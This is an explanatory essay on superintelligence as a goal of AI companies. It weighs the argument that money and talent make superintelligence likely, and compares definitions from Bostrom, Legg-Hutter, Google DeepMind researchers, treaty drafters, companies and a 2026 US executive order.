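# Superintelligence as a research goal: how it is defined, and whether money and talent make it likely

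## The goal of building superintelligence and the argument that it will be reached

Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is AI that far exceeds human performance in nearly all cognitive domains. Nobody has built it. For decades, mainly mathematicians, philosophers and novelists discussed the idea. Since about 2024, several companies have said they are trying to build it, and they have raised large sums and hired many well-known researchers to do so. Some people infer from the size of this effort that it will probably succeed. Whether they are right depends on how AI systems improve, what exactly the companies are aiming for, and how comparable efforts have turned out.

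### How a frontier model comes about

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. These models are neural networks, which are very large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. At the start of training, the parameters are more or less random. A computer runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. For a language model such as the ones behind ChatGPT, the first stage of training is predicting the next fragment of text in a huge collection of documents. Later stages rely on reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things and the actions that earn a reward become more likely. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds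 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*, compares this to conditioning in psychology.

Attempts to build superintelligence depend on four inputs: compute, data, algorithms and researchers. Compute is the arithmetic that specialised chips do in data centres, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Data is the text, images and practice tasks that a neural network learns from. Algorithms are the network's design and training method, and better ones reach the same performance with less compute. Researchers look for these better algorithms. A company with enough money can buy chips and hire researchers, but hiring them doesn't guarantee that they will find better algorithms. Much of the disagreement about superintelligence is over how reliably they will.

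Researchers also sort AI systems by breadth. Narrow AI does one kind of task, sometimes better than anyone alive. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could play chess and nothing else. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would roughly match a person across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence would have that breadth and be far better than people in almost every area. Different authors draw these lines in different places, which matters when someone predicts when AI will reach AGI or superintelligence.

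### From a 1965 paper to company mission statements

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form. In a 1959 passage, reprinted in Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline of early writing on the subject, Good imagined using a sufficiently good machine to design an even better one. He wrote that an "explosion" would follow, that people would hand all problems of science and technology over to machines, and that the outcome might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race.

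*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, which would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century.

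Good also favoured building the machine, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building it early. He expected it to incorporate "vast artificial neural circuitry", which is a fair description of what frontier developers now train. He also thought that designing it would require a better understanding of the human brain or human thought, but developers have mostly gone ahead without that understanding.

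The philosopher Nick Bostrom did the most to replace Good's term with "superintelligence". His 1998 paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Bostrom estimated the brain's processing power, asked when computer hardware would match it and how long the software would take, and made a case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the subject to a much wider readership. In it he considered other routes, such as enhancing human cognition, but judged AI the most plausible. He was also more guarded about timing than in the paper. He gave human-level machine intelligence a fairly sizeable chance of arriving by mid-century, allowed that it might come considerably sooner or much later, and thought superintelligence might follow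 fairly soon afterwards.

Companies had started to take an interest by then. Three founders started DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google later bought it. Kahn describes it as the first company whose primary mission was to make AI that could rival or exceed human intelligence. OpenAI followed in 2015. Its chief executive, Sam Altman (2025), recalled in *Reflections* that the founders started it because they believed AGI was possible. When OpenAI's leaders wrote about superintelligence in 2023, they focused mostly on how the world should govern it. In *Reflections*, published in January 2025, Altman wrote that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it" and was beginning to aim beyond that, at "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". In June, Altman (2025) wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "before anything else, we are a superintelligence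 research company".

In June 2024, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Levy, a former OpenAI colleague, and Daniel Gross, who had worked on AI at Apple (Fortune, 2024). On its website, the company states "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence" and promises investors and recruits that product cycles will not distract from it. The founders call the company a "straight-shot" laboratory, meaning that it intends to work directly on superintelligence and sell nothing until it succeeds.

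Meta already had billions of users and a large business when it took up the goal. At the end of June 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, brought the company's AI work together in Meta Superintelligence Labs and put Alexandr Wang, the former head of the data-labelling company Scale AI, in charge as chief AI officer. "Developing superintelligence is coming into sight", he told staff in a memo obtained by Fortune (2025). In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a public letter published a month later, he promised everyone a superintelligence that would know them well and help them reach their own goals, probably through devices such as glasses. He contrasted this with the aim of unnamed others in the industry who, he said, want to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work. A personal assistant of this kind falls short of the machine Good described, and Zuckerberg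 and Sutskever may not mean the same thing by "superintelligence".

The most recent companies to adopt the goal are start-ups that journalists call "neolabs". Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, cites The Economist's count of 29 founded within two years. Kahn writes as if neolabs in general aimed to build superintelligence, which overstates it a little. Singh notes that Thinking Machines Lab, one of the best known, instead aims to build AI that extends human will and judgement. Two of the neolabs that appeared in 2026 do fit Kahn's description, and each has its own theory of how to build superintelligence.

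Ineffable Intelligence is the London company of David Silver, a former DeepMind researcher closely associated with reinforcement learning. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, which Huang and Lin wrote for the investment firm Sequoia, gives the company's mission as "to make first contact with superintelligence". Silver wants to build what he calls a superlearner, which would discover everything from motor skills upwards through its own experience, without pre-training.

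Recursive Superintelligence (usually called Recursive) launched publicly in May 2026 and plans to build superintelligence through Good's mechanism. The company called AI that improves itself the "fastest path to superintelligence" in its launch announcement, quoted in The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*. It plans to automate AI research first and other sciences afterwards. Its chief executive, Richard Socher, gave the reasoning as "AI is code, and AI can code" in a press release that Amazon (2026) published about a cloud-computing deal.

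Several technical approaches are under way at once. This gives the overall effort more than one chance to succeed, but it also divides the money and people among projects that may not have the same goal.

### The argument from money and talent

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, state the argument clearly, although they want to stop the effort to build superintelligence. The title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is their thesis, and they answer readers' objections in an online supplement.

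One objection is that developers will run short of data, electricity or funding. In *Won’t we run out of data before AI goes all the way?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people learn from far less data than current AI systems need and run on about 100 watts, so general intelligence is possible in principle with that little data and power. A data shortage would therefore delay developers only until somebody invented a more efficient method. AI has already been getting more efficient. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

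They argue more generally that humanity has "a pretty strong track record of success" when it puts its best minds and resources into "something known to be possible". AI is attracting both. Skilled AI researchers routinely earn seven-figure salaries, a few leaders earn nine figures, and annual private investment runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect the funding for AI to last. It collapsed during the AI "winters" between the 1970s and the 1990s, which they attribute to governments that paid for research, saw no results and lost patience. Today private investors pay, and products such as ChatGPT bring in revenue, so no public body could cut off the funding.

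A companion page, *But aren’t there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?*, lists obstacles that AI researchers have already overcome. For decades computers could barely tell pictures of cats from pictures of cars, until three researchers at the University of Toronto built the neural network AlexNet in 2012. Computers could not beat the best players at Go, a board game with far more possible moves than chess, until 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by combining neural networks with a search through possible moves. The same team then generalised the method into AlphaZero, which also mastered chess and the Japanese game shogi. Chatbots conversed poorly until the transformer, a network design that underlies today's language models, matured enough to yield GPT-3 in 2020. In July 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares saw long-term memory and consistent planning as the next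 obstacle, since AI systems lacked them badly enough to struggle with the video game Pokémon. They expected researchers to overcome this too, partly because there are now so many more researchers. By their figures, the number of research teams has grown sixfold since 2012 and private investment more than twentyfold.

They say "it isn't clear" whether big obstacles remain and describe the field as largely "flying blind". AI techniques could still stall and give humanity a respite, and nobody knows how long any important obstacles would take to overcome. But they claim that researchers will *probably* overcome them, and that the work will go on unless humanity forbids it, which they want humanity to do.

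Altman shares the prediction but draws the opposite conclusion. In *The Gentle Singularity* he wrote that the field had already done the least likely part of the work, and in July 2026 Fortune (2026) quoted him calling the prospect "incredible, hugely positive, awesome for the world". Others hold both attitudes. Clune co-founded Recursive, yet he says in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks* that he takes the dangers of superintelligence extremely seriously and has lost sleep over them.

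The argument that superintelligence will be reached has to be judged on its premises, because people who want to build it and people who want to ban it both have a motive to predict it. A company that is raising money gains from investors who think the goal is close. That motive can't explain why Yudkowsky and Soares make the same prediction, but they are campaigning for a ban, and a campaign to ban something gains from the belief that it is coming.

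### The argument in six premises

None of these authors lays the argument out step by step. Put in order, it needs something like the following.

1. The goal is possible. The brain shows that a physical system can be generally intelligent on modest power. The premise adds that a system far better than the brain can also exist, and that people are able to build one.
2. The inputs are very large and will last. Money, chips and researchers keep coming for as long as the work takes, and no crash, shortage or ban cuts them off first.
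3. Inputs produce capability. More compute, data and research effort yield more capable systems, and go on doing so as the remaining problems get harder.
4. Efforts of this kind usually succeed. When people have put comparable talent and resources into a goal they knew to be possible, they have mostly reached it.
5. Milestones have arrived early. AI systems have passed earlier tests sooner than forecasters expected, so today's forecasts may also put the remaining ones too late.
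6. Human-level AI leads on to superintelligence. Once machines can do AI research as well as people, they or their makers go on to build something far better. This is Good's step.

The argument needs four of these premises: that superintelligence is possible, that the inputs will last, that they will convert into capability, and that AI can go from human level to superintelligence. If any of these fails, the argument no longer supports its conclusion. The records of past programmes and past milestones are supporting evidence. They give reasons to trust the argument without knowing in detail how the remaining problems will be solved, but someone could reject both and still accept the conclusion on technical grounds.

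A chain of likely steps can be less likely than it feels. If a reader gives each of the four links a 90% chance, taking the earlier ones as given, the chance that all four hold is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. At 80% a link, it is about 41%. Muehlhauser (2012), in a chapter on the prospects for an intelligence explosion, gives a similar warning about detailed stories of the future. He also separates two of the claims above: that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, and that, if it comes, there is a good chance that vastly superhuman AI will follow.

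### Likely ever and likely soon

The same six premises can support two conclusions that people often confuse. One is that somebody will build superintelligence eventually. The other is that it will happen soon, within the planning horizon of a company or a government. Altman expressed both in one sentence in September 2024, but he was confident only of the first. He wrote that superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days", that it might take longer, and that he was confident of getting there. Fortune (2024) pointed out that 2,000 days is about five and a half years and 5,000 is almost fourteen, which puts his window roughly between 2030 and 2038.

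The claim that superintelligence will ever be built needs much weaker premises than the claim that it will be built soon. Funding could collapse for twenty years and a later generation could still resume the work, as happened after the earlier AI winters. For superintelligence to arrive soon, funding has to last through particular years, capability has to keep rising at roughly its recent pace, and the gap between AGI and superintelligence has to be short. Altman has doubted that the gap will be short. In December 2024, in remarks that Time quotes, he expected "a long continuation" from AGI to superintelligence. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil put human-level AI at around 2029 and the merging of people with computers at around 2045. A predicted date for AGI therefore can't be treated as a predicted date for superintelligence.

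In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue only that superintelligence will be built at some point "unless humanity steps in", and they give no year. Good's deadline of 2000 passed without an ultraintelligent machine, which showed that his forecast was wrong but did not refute his argument about the intelligence explosion. Bostrom's 1998 forecast runs until about 2033.

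## What the word superintelligence means

Whether Bostrom's forecast comes true will depend on what people accept as superintelligence. Most definitions compare a machine with human beings, whether a typical adult, the best expert in each field, or thousands of experts working together. One definition is a formula that doesn't refer to human beings. Campaigners, companies and the United States government use the word in other senses, and ordinary software already meets the government's definition. Because some definitions are much easier to meet than others, the same money and talent could make success likely by one definition and unlikely by another.

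### Better than any single person

The best-known definition, from Bostrom's 2014 book, covers any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of ...". This clearly excludes Deep Blue, a chess computer, but it is harder to apply to systems with broader abilities. Bostrom put no number on "greatly" or "virtually all", so one reader could accept a system that loses to people in a tenth of all domains and another could reject it. He also didn't specify which humans a system should be compared with.

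His 1998 paper was clearer on that last point, since it used the best human brains in each field as the comparison. He also explained why a company or the scientific community is not a superintelligence, although either can do things that no individual can. Neither is a single intellect, and both do badly at many things that one person does easily; the scientific community, for example, can't hold a conversation.

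Bostrom admitted in the book that his definition was vague, and he described three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform anything that exists today. A quality superintelligence thinks better than people do, roughly as people think better than other animals. A system could have one of these forms without the others. For example, a human-level mind running a thousand times faster would do almost three years of thinking in a day, but might never have an idea that a clever person couldn't.

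In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind graded AI systems by comparing their performance with people's. A level 1 system equals or slightly beats an unskilled person. A level 2 system performs at or above the 50th percentile of skilled adults, level 3 at or above the 90th, and level 4 at or above the 99th. A level 5 system outperforms everyone. The researchers grade narrow and general systems separately. A general system must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, and they call one that reaches level 5 artificial superintelligence. They rated AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, at level 5 as a narrow system and ChatGPT at level 1 as a general one.

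Percentiles are easier to test than "greatly", because an evaluator can find the best people at a task and see whether the machine beats them. But the scale doesn't measure by how much. A system slightly better than the world's best at each task would reach the top level, though it probably wouldn't meet Bostrom's definition.

AGI also has competing definitions. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) lists this alongside several others. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, defines AGI as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". A group led by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. *From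 AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) sets a lower standard, matching the median person on most cognitive tasks.

These definitions differ widely. A system that met OpenAI's would beat people at most paid work, which is much of the way to what Bostrom described. A system could meet Genewein and colleagues' definition and still be useless as a lawyer, because the median person has never studied law, though they don't expect this to happen because current models are already superhuman in many respects. Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued in *Nature* in 2026 that AI already has human-level intelligence. People can therefore agree about what existing systems can do and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived. Changes in wording also change the dates that experts give in surveys.

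### The Legg-Hutter score and AIXI

In 2007 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter tried to define intelligence for any machine whatever, without using people as the yardstick. In words, intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In symbols:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

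- π is the agent: a rule that picks the next action from everything the agent has seen and done so far.
- μ is an environment: a rule that answers each action with an observation and a reward, which is a number. The reward defines the task.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate, with the total reward in each capped at 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ.
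- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates it on some fixed reference computer.
- Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the agent's score, which lies between 0 and 1.

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight. If the shortest program for one game is 10 bits long and the shortest program for another is 30, the first game has a weight of about one in a thousand and the second about one in a billion. The same reward therefore adds about a million times as much to the score in the first game as in the second. Some such weighting is needed because E contains infinitely many environments, and their rewards would otherwise add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter chose to favor simplicity because of Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations deserve more credence.

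Nobody can compute the score. Finding a 500-bit program for an environment proves that K(μ) is at most 500, but proving that it is exactly 500 requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those programs keep running, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which programs will eventually stop. There are also infinitely many environments to try the agent in.

Hutter had already described the agent that gets the highest possible score, which he called AIXI. It starts by treating every computable environment as one it might be in, with simpler ones more probable. After each observation, it uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of environments that predicted the observation and lower the probability of the others. To choose an action, it calculates how much reward each possible plan would bring in each environment, averages these rewards according to the environments'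 current probabilities, and takes the first step of the plan with the highest average.

Suppose AIXI faces two levers and the left one has given a reward three times. AIXI rules out every possible environment in which the left lever never gives a reward. It keeps many in which the right lever gives twice as much, because nothing has contradicted them. It will therefore try the right lever if the likely benefit of finding out is greater than the reward it gives up by not pulling the left. It explores without a separate instruction to do so, and stops when there is nothing useful left to learn.

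AIXI is the best agent on average, but Genewein and colleagues point out that a specialised algorithm may beat it on a particular set of benchmarks. They add that AIXI is a method of learning, so the fair comparison is with the design and training procedure of a language model. A trained model should be compared only with an AIXI that has had the same training data. AIXI is incomputable, but researchers have written programs that approximate it and provably improve with more computing power. One from 2011 learned noughts and crosses and a simplified Pac-Man. The brute-force versions need enormous increases in computation for each small gain. Genewein and colleagues compare the theory to thermodynamics, which doesn't explain how to build a modern combustion engine.

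The score is useful for defining superintelligence because it is continuous. Nothing in it marks the human level as special, and there is a lot of room between a person and AIXI. Genewein and colleagues, who include both Legg and Hutter, draw this conclusion from the score. But it has no cut-off, so even if somebody could compute it, they would still have to decide how high a superintelligence must score.

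A more damaging problem is that K(μ) depends on the reference computer. Changing the computer alters K by no more than a fixed number of bits, which theorists often treat as harmless, but a difference of 100 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30. Jan Leike and Hutter himself showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that an unlucky choice of reference computer makes AIXI behave disastrously, and concluded that the Legg-Hutter score is entirely subjective. So the formula, which was meant to avoid human judgement, still depends on it for the choice of computer.

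The weighting also favours tasks that few people care about. Simulating a hospital would take a very long program, so skill at running hospitals barely affects the score. Genewein and colleagues suggest restricting E to tasks of human interest, but a strict restriction would invalidate many of the proofs about AIXI. Somebody would also have to say which tasks interest humans, a problem shared by Bostrom's phrase "domains of interest".

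### Better than tens of thousands of experts

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein et al., Google DeepMind, June 2026, later revised) gives the most demanding definition of those that use humans as the benchmark. It defines a superintelligence as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and in virtually all domains of human activity. Its example is a group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, using the technology and knowledge of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably do better than this group in a tenth of the time or less. With 20,000 experts, that would mean beating 200,000 person-years of work within one year.

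The definition starts the comparison group with 2010 technology because a group with unlimited technology could in principle build a superintelligence and use it to solve the problem. No machine could then ever beat the group. The deep-learning boom had not begun in 2010, and Genewein and colleagues judge that ten years from that starting point would not be enough to build a superintelligence.

They considered another test, in which a machine counts as superintelligent once a large group of people can add nothing to its performance. They rejected it because the bar could be much higher, and because readers might conclude that people would be obsolete, even though somebody would still have to want the machine's work and find it worthwhile.

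Comparing one AI system with a large group of people is fairer than it may look, because the system can run as many copies at once. Genewein and colleagues allow one superintelligence to consist of millions of instances working in parallel, and they chose a high bar partly to avoid deciding where an individual ends and a collective begins. Bostrom's 1998 reason for excluding companies doesn't apply to such a system, because each copy could hold a conversation.

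Their speed requirement is hard to reconcile with their own list of limits. They stress that a superintelligence would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful: it could not send signals faster than light, solve the halting problem or learn what no measurement reveals. Experiments that nobody can simulate would still have to run their full length. If a drug trial has to follow patients for five years, a brilliant designer can't shorten it to six months. Unless such work counts among the exceptions that "virtually all" permits, no system could ever qualify. Treating it as an exception is the sensible reading, but the requirement then leaves out a fair amount of medicine and biology.

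The high bar matters most for the last premise of the argument from money and talent, the step from human-level AI to superintelligence. On Morris and colleagues' scale, developers have to get from AI that matches a typical skilled adult to AI that is slightly better than the best one. Under Genewein and colleagues' definition, they have to get from AI that matches a single median person to AI that is better than a whole research field.

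### Definitions for a ban

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation in the United States, published a short Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably. The introduction describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This is close to Bostrom's definition and equally vague about how large a lead counts as significant. The vagueness hardly matters for a petition, since the tens of thousands of people who signed only had to agree on a general direction.

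*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains a draft treaty. Its authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as Yudkowsky and Soares do. They define superintelligence as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks" and AGI as AI that performs at human level across all cognitive domains. They worry about a danger threshold, at which AI is "capable enough to permanently disempower humanity". An AI system might cross that threshold without being superintelligent by their definition, for example if it could overthrow governments but wrote mediocre novels.

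Nobody can safely test for the danger threshold, since the only conclusive proof that a system can disempower humanity would be that it had done so. Scher and colleagues therefore propose limiting the computing power used to train a model. Their agreement would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and anyone could train freely below that. Groups of more than 16 H100s (a high-end Nvidia AI chip), or their equivalent, could operate only in monitored facilities. By a rough calculation, 16 of these chips at half their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic would need about a week to reach the lower limit and about two years to reach the upper one, so a small hidden cluster would be slow to reach the banned range.

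The upper limit is far below superintelligence. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so a new training run of either size would break the agreement. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because, they say, nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. They also want to stop before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research, since such an AGI might produce superintelligence within months or a few years.

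A limit on computing power also becomes outdated, because better algorithms make a run of 10^24 FLOP yield a more capable model each year. The draft therefore restricts research into better algorithms and lets the parties change the limits. Limiting compute is a reasonable way to run a ban under uncertainty, but it would be a poor way to find out whether superintelligence exists, because two models with the same training compute can differ enormously in what they can do.

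### How fast a system learns

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, think the field has the wrong target. In their view, human intelligence isn't general at all, and people are good at what evolution required of them but can't see how many other things they are bad at. Magnus Carlsen may be the best chess player in history, but a program that plays much better isn't hard to write, so they conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards.

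The paper that proposes Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) sorts definitions by whether a system must already be able to do tasks or only be able to learn them, and by which tasks count: all tasks, all important tasks, all tasks humans can do, or only the important tasks humans can do. It defines an SAI as a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks humans can't do. The proposed measure is how quickly a system acquires new skills. The paper predicts that such systems will be specialised or made of specialised parts, and argues that protein folding and laundry, for example, should be handled by different AIs.

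Hassabis replied to the underlying argument in December 2025, saying that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed with him. Hassabis argues that a brain is general because, with enough time, memory and data, it could learn anything that a computer can compute. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that no brain has unlimited time or memory, and that under real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. Both claims can be true, because Hassabis is talking about what a brain could learn in principle and LeCun's group about what it can learn in a lifetime. A definition of superintelligence requires only that machines do better than people at the things people care about.

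The case against generality also relies on the "no free lunch" theorem, which proves that no learning algorithm beats all others when every possible problem counts equally. But real-world problems share a lot of structure, so they aren't an even sample of all possible problems, and the Legg-Hutter score gives more weight to simple ones. Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system which spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has nothing left for each. This assumes that every task needs its own share, but a skill such as reading helps with both law and medicine. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks have a common structure.

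Their emphasis on learning is still valuable. A system that can pick up an unfamiliar job in an afternoon is more impressive, and probably more dangerous, than one that has memorised a thousand jobs, and a test of finished skills may not distinguish them. But SAI doesn't get rid of generality, since "any task humans can do" is about as broad as a definition gets. Goldfeder and colleagues admit that they haven't defined which tasks outside the human range are useful. Comparing learning speed also requires a list of tasks. If one system learns chess in an hour and contract law in a year, and another does the reverse, we can't say which is the faster learner overall without deciding how much weight to give each task.

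### Personal and humanist superintelligence

Companies tend to put an adjective in front of "superintelligence", which shifts attention from how capable the system is to whom it serves. When Zuckerberg promised everyone a "personal superintelligence", he didn't say how well it would have to perform. Nobody could therefore prove Meta wrong if it announced one whenever its assistant seemed good enough.

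Microsoft calls its version "humanist superintelligence". In November 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs the company's consumer AI division, announced a team to work on it. He described it as very advanced AI that always serves people and stays within limits they set, in contrast to an unbounded system with a high degree of autonomy. He expected it to concentrate on particular problems, such as medical diagnosis. A machine that is superhuman only at diagnosis would not be a superintelligence by the definitions above. Genewein and colleagues explicitly exclude AlphaFold, which is similarly narrow.

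Which companies count as pursuing superintelligence depends on the definition. If Meta and Microsoft mean something less than Bostrom did, part of the money behind "superintelligence" is paying for good assistants and specialised tools. Some of the same research and data centres would also help build what Bostrom described, so the money is still relevant to that larger goal. But either company could reach its own target without settling whether money and talent make Bostrom's version likely.

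### Executive Order 14434

The United States government now uses the word for AI of any kind. President Donald Trump began calling AI "super intelligence" in September 2026, although Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, noted that the phrase already had a technical meaning. On 29 September Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, reports, websites and other non-statutory documents. Under the order, the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms in any applicable setting. Hindustan Times published the full text in *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*. The newspaper attributed the change to AI's unpopularity and cited a poll in which 71% of respondents preferred stricter guardrails.

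The order defines "Super Intelligence" by reusing the definition of artificial intelligence in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the United States Code. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people have set. It is broad enough to include spam filters and software that recommends films, so in federal usage both now count as Super Intelligence.

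Trump's order also gave his science and technology adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to send him draft legislation with a federal definition of Super Intelligence. The draft must reflect the capabilities praised in the order's opening section, including the power to "amplify human ingenuity", and assess whether the new definition should modify, extend or replace the existing one. No draft appears to have become public by 4 December, but the adviser may still have met the deadline. The law firm Arnold & Porter noted in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order leaves open whether the public will ever see the proposal.

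Only Congress can change the statute, and Trump's opponents will control Congress from January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate after the midterm elections. It also cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was reworking the FRONTIER Act, a bill on advanced AI. Her changes would add disclosure and audit rules for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Such a law would regulate something companies do, so it could work without a definition of superintelligence.

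For now the order binds only the executive branch. Arnold & Porter advise that it imposes no obligations on private parties and carries no penalties. But Trump posted on 8 October that the White House considers people who still say "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY". In late November he announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates listed companies, would make the new term mandatory. Neither the commission nor the White House immediately gave details, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026). A binding rule could conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech.

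As a result, the phrase no longer has a reliable meaning in American documents. The federal definition is broad enough to include spam filters, so under that definition the Statement on Superintelligence would call for banning them. Six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on the same day as the order. The accord covers controls and audits for frontier models, and signing it doesn't show whether those companies are close to what Bostrom or Good had in mind.

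### One system under every definition

Suppose a company builds a system that does better than any single expert at nearly all work people do on a computer. It writes better software than the best programmer and better contracts than the best lawyer. But it has no body, and it can't match large teams, such as the thousands of engineers who design an airliner.

| Definition | Is it superintelligent? | What decides it |
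|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's 2014 book | Perhaps | How large its lead is, and how much of life away from a computer counts as a domain of interest |
| Morris and colleagues, level 5 | Probably | It beats every individual at a wide range of non-physical tasks, and the scale ignores teams |
| Legg-Hutter score | No answer | The score has no cut-off, and nobody can compute it |
| Genewein and colleagues | No | It loses to large groups of experts |
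| Statement on Superintelligence | Perhaps | Whether its lead is significant, and whether nearly all computer work is "essentially all" cognitive work |
| Scher and colleagues, written definition | No | "All cognitive tasks" allows no exceptions |
| Scher and colleagues, danger threshold | Unknown | What it can get access to and how well people defend themselves, as well as its skill |
| Goldfeder and colleagues, SAI | Unknown | How quickly it learns new tasks, including physical ones |
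| Meta's personal superintelligence | Unknown | Whether it helps individual users with their own goals |
| Microsoft's humanist superintelligence | Unknown | Whether it stays within limits that people set |
| Executive Order 14434 | Yes | It is AI |

The system would very likely be an AGI under OpenAI's charter, since people do a large part of valuable work on computers. Genewein and colleagues would place it somewhere above AGI. They grant that a system which only equals experts across a broad set of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence, but they keep their higher bar.

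A system that beats any single expert but loses to large teams might not stay at that level for long. If every copy is better than the best expert, and the copies work together as well as human experts do, then 20,000 copies should beat 20,000 experts. The system would keep losing only if its copies cooperated badly, the company couldn't afford to run enough of them, or the teams' advantage came from work away from a computer, such as laboratory work. Closing the gap between the definition of Morris and colleagues and that of Genewein and colleagues might take only enough chips and good organisation. It could also be the hardest part, since nobody has yet organised AI systems on that scale and got the results of a research field out of them.

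### Whether a definition can be both measurable and general

Goldfeder and colleagues want a definition to be feasible, internally consistent and assessable, and they find that the popular definitions of AGI each fail at least one of these criteria. Their criticism reflects a broader objection that no definition can be both general and measurable, because a general definition covers an unlimited number of tasks and a test can include only a limited number.

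This is too pessimistic, because evaluators can test a random sample of tasks, just as pollsters question a sample of people. If they draw 1,000 tasks at random and a system beats the experts at some share of them, the true share lies within about three percentage points of that figure 19 times out of 20, however many tasks there are in total. Legg and Joel Veness applied this idea to the Legg-Hutter score in 2011. They generated random programs in a minimal programming language, used each one as an environment and averaged the rewards each agent collected. The result is an estimate and depends on the language, but it measures something very general.

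Sampling can also test a claim about "virtually all" tasks if someone gives the phrase a number, such as 99%. A system with a true success rate of 99% would have only about a 5% chance of winning 300 random tasks in a row (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05), so 300 straight wins would be good evidence of a rate at least that high. Scher and colleagues instead use the word "all", a claim that sampling can refute with a single failure but can't establish, however many tasks the system wins.

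Whoever defines superintelligence still has to choose which population of tasks to sample from. The imaginary system above would do superbly on a random sample of paid computer work but badly on a random sample of what adults do in a week, which includes cooking, driving and calming a child. Neither population is the correct one, and a company with investors to please has a reason to choose paid computer work.

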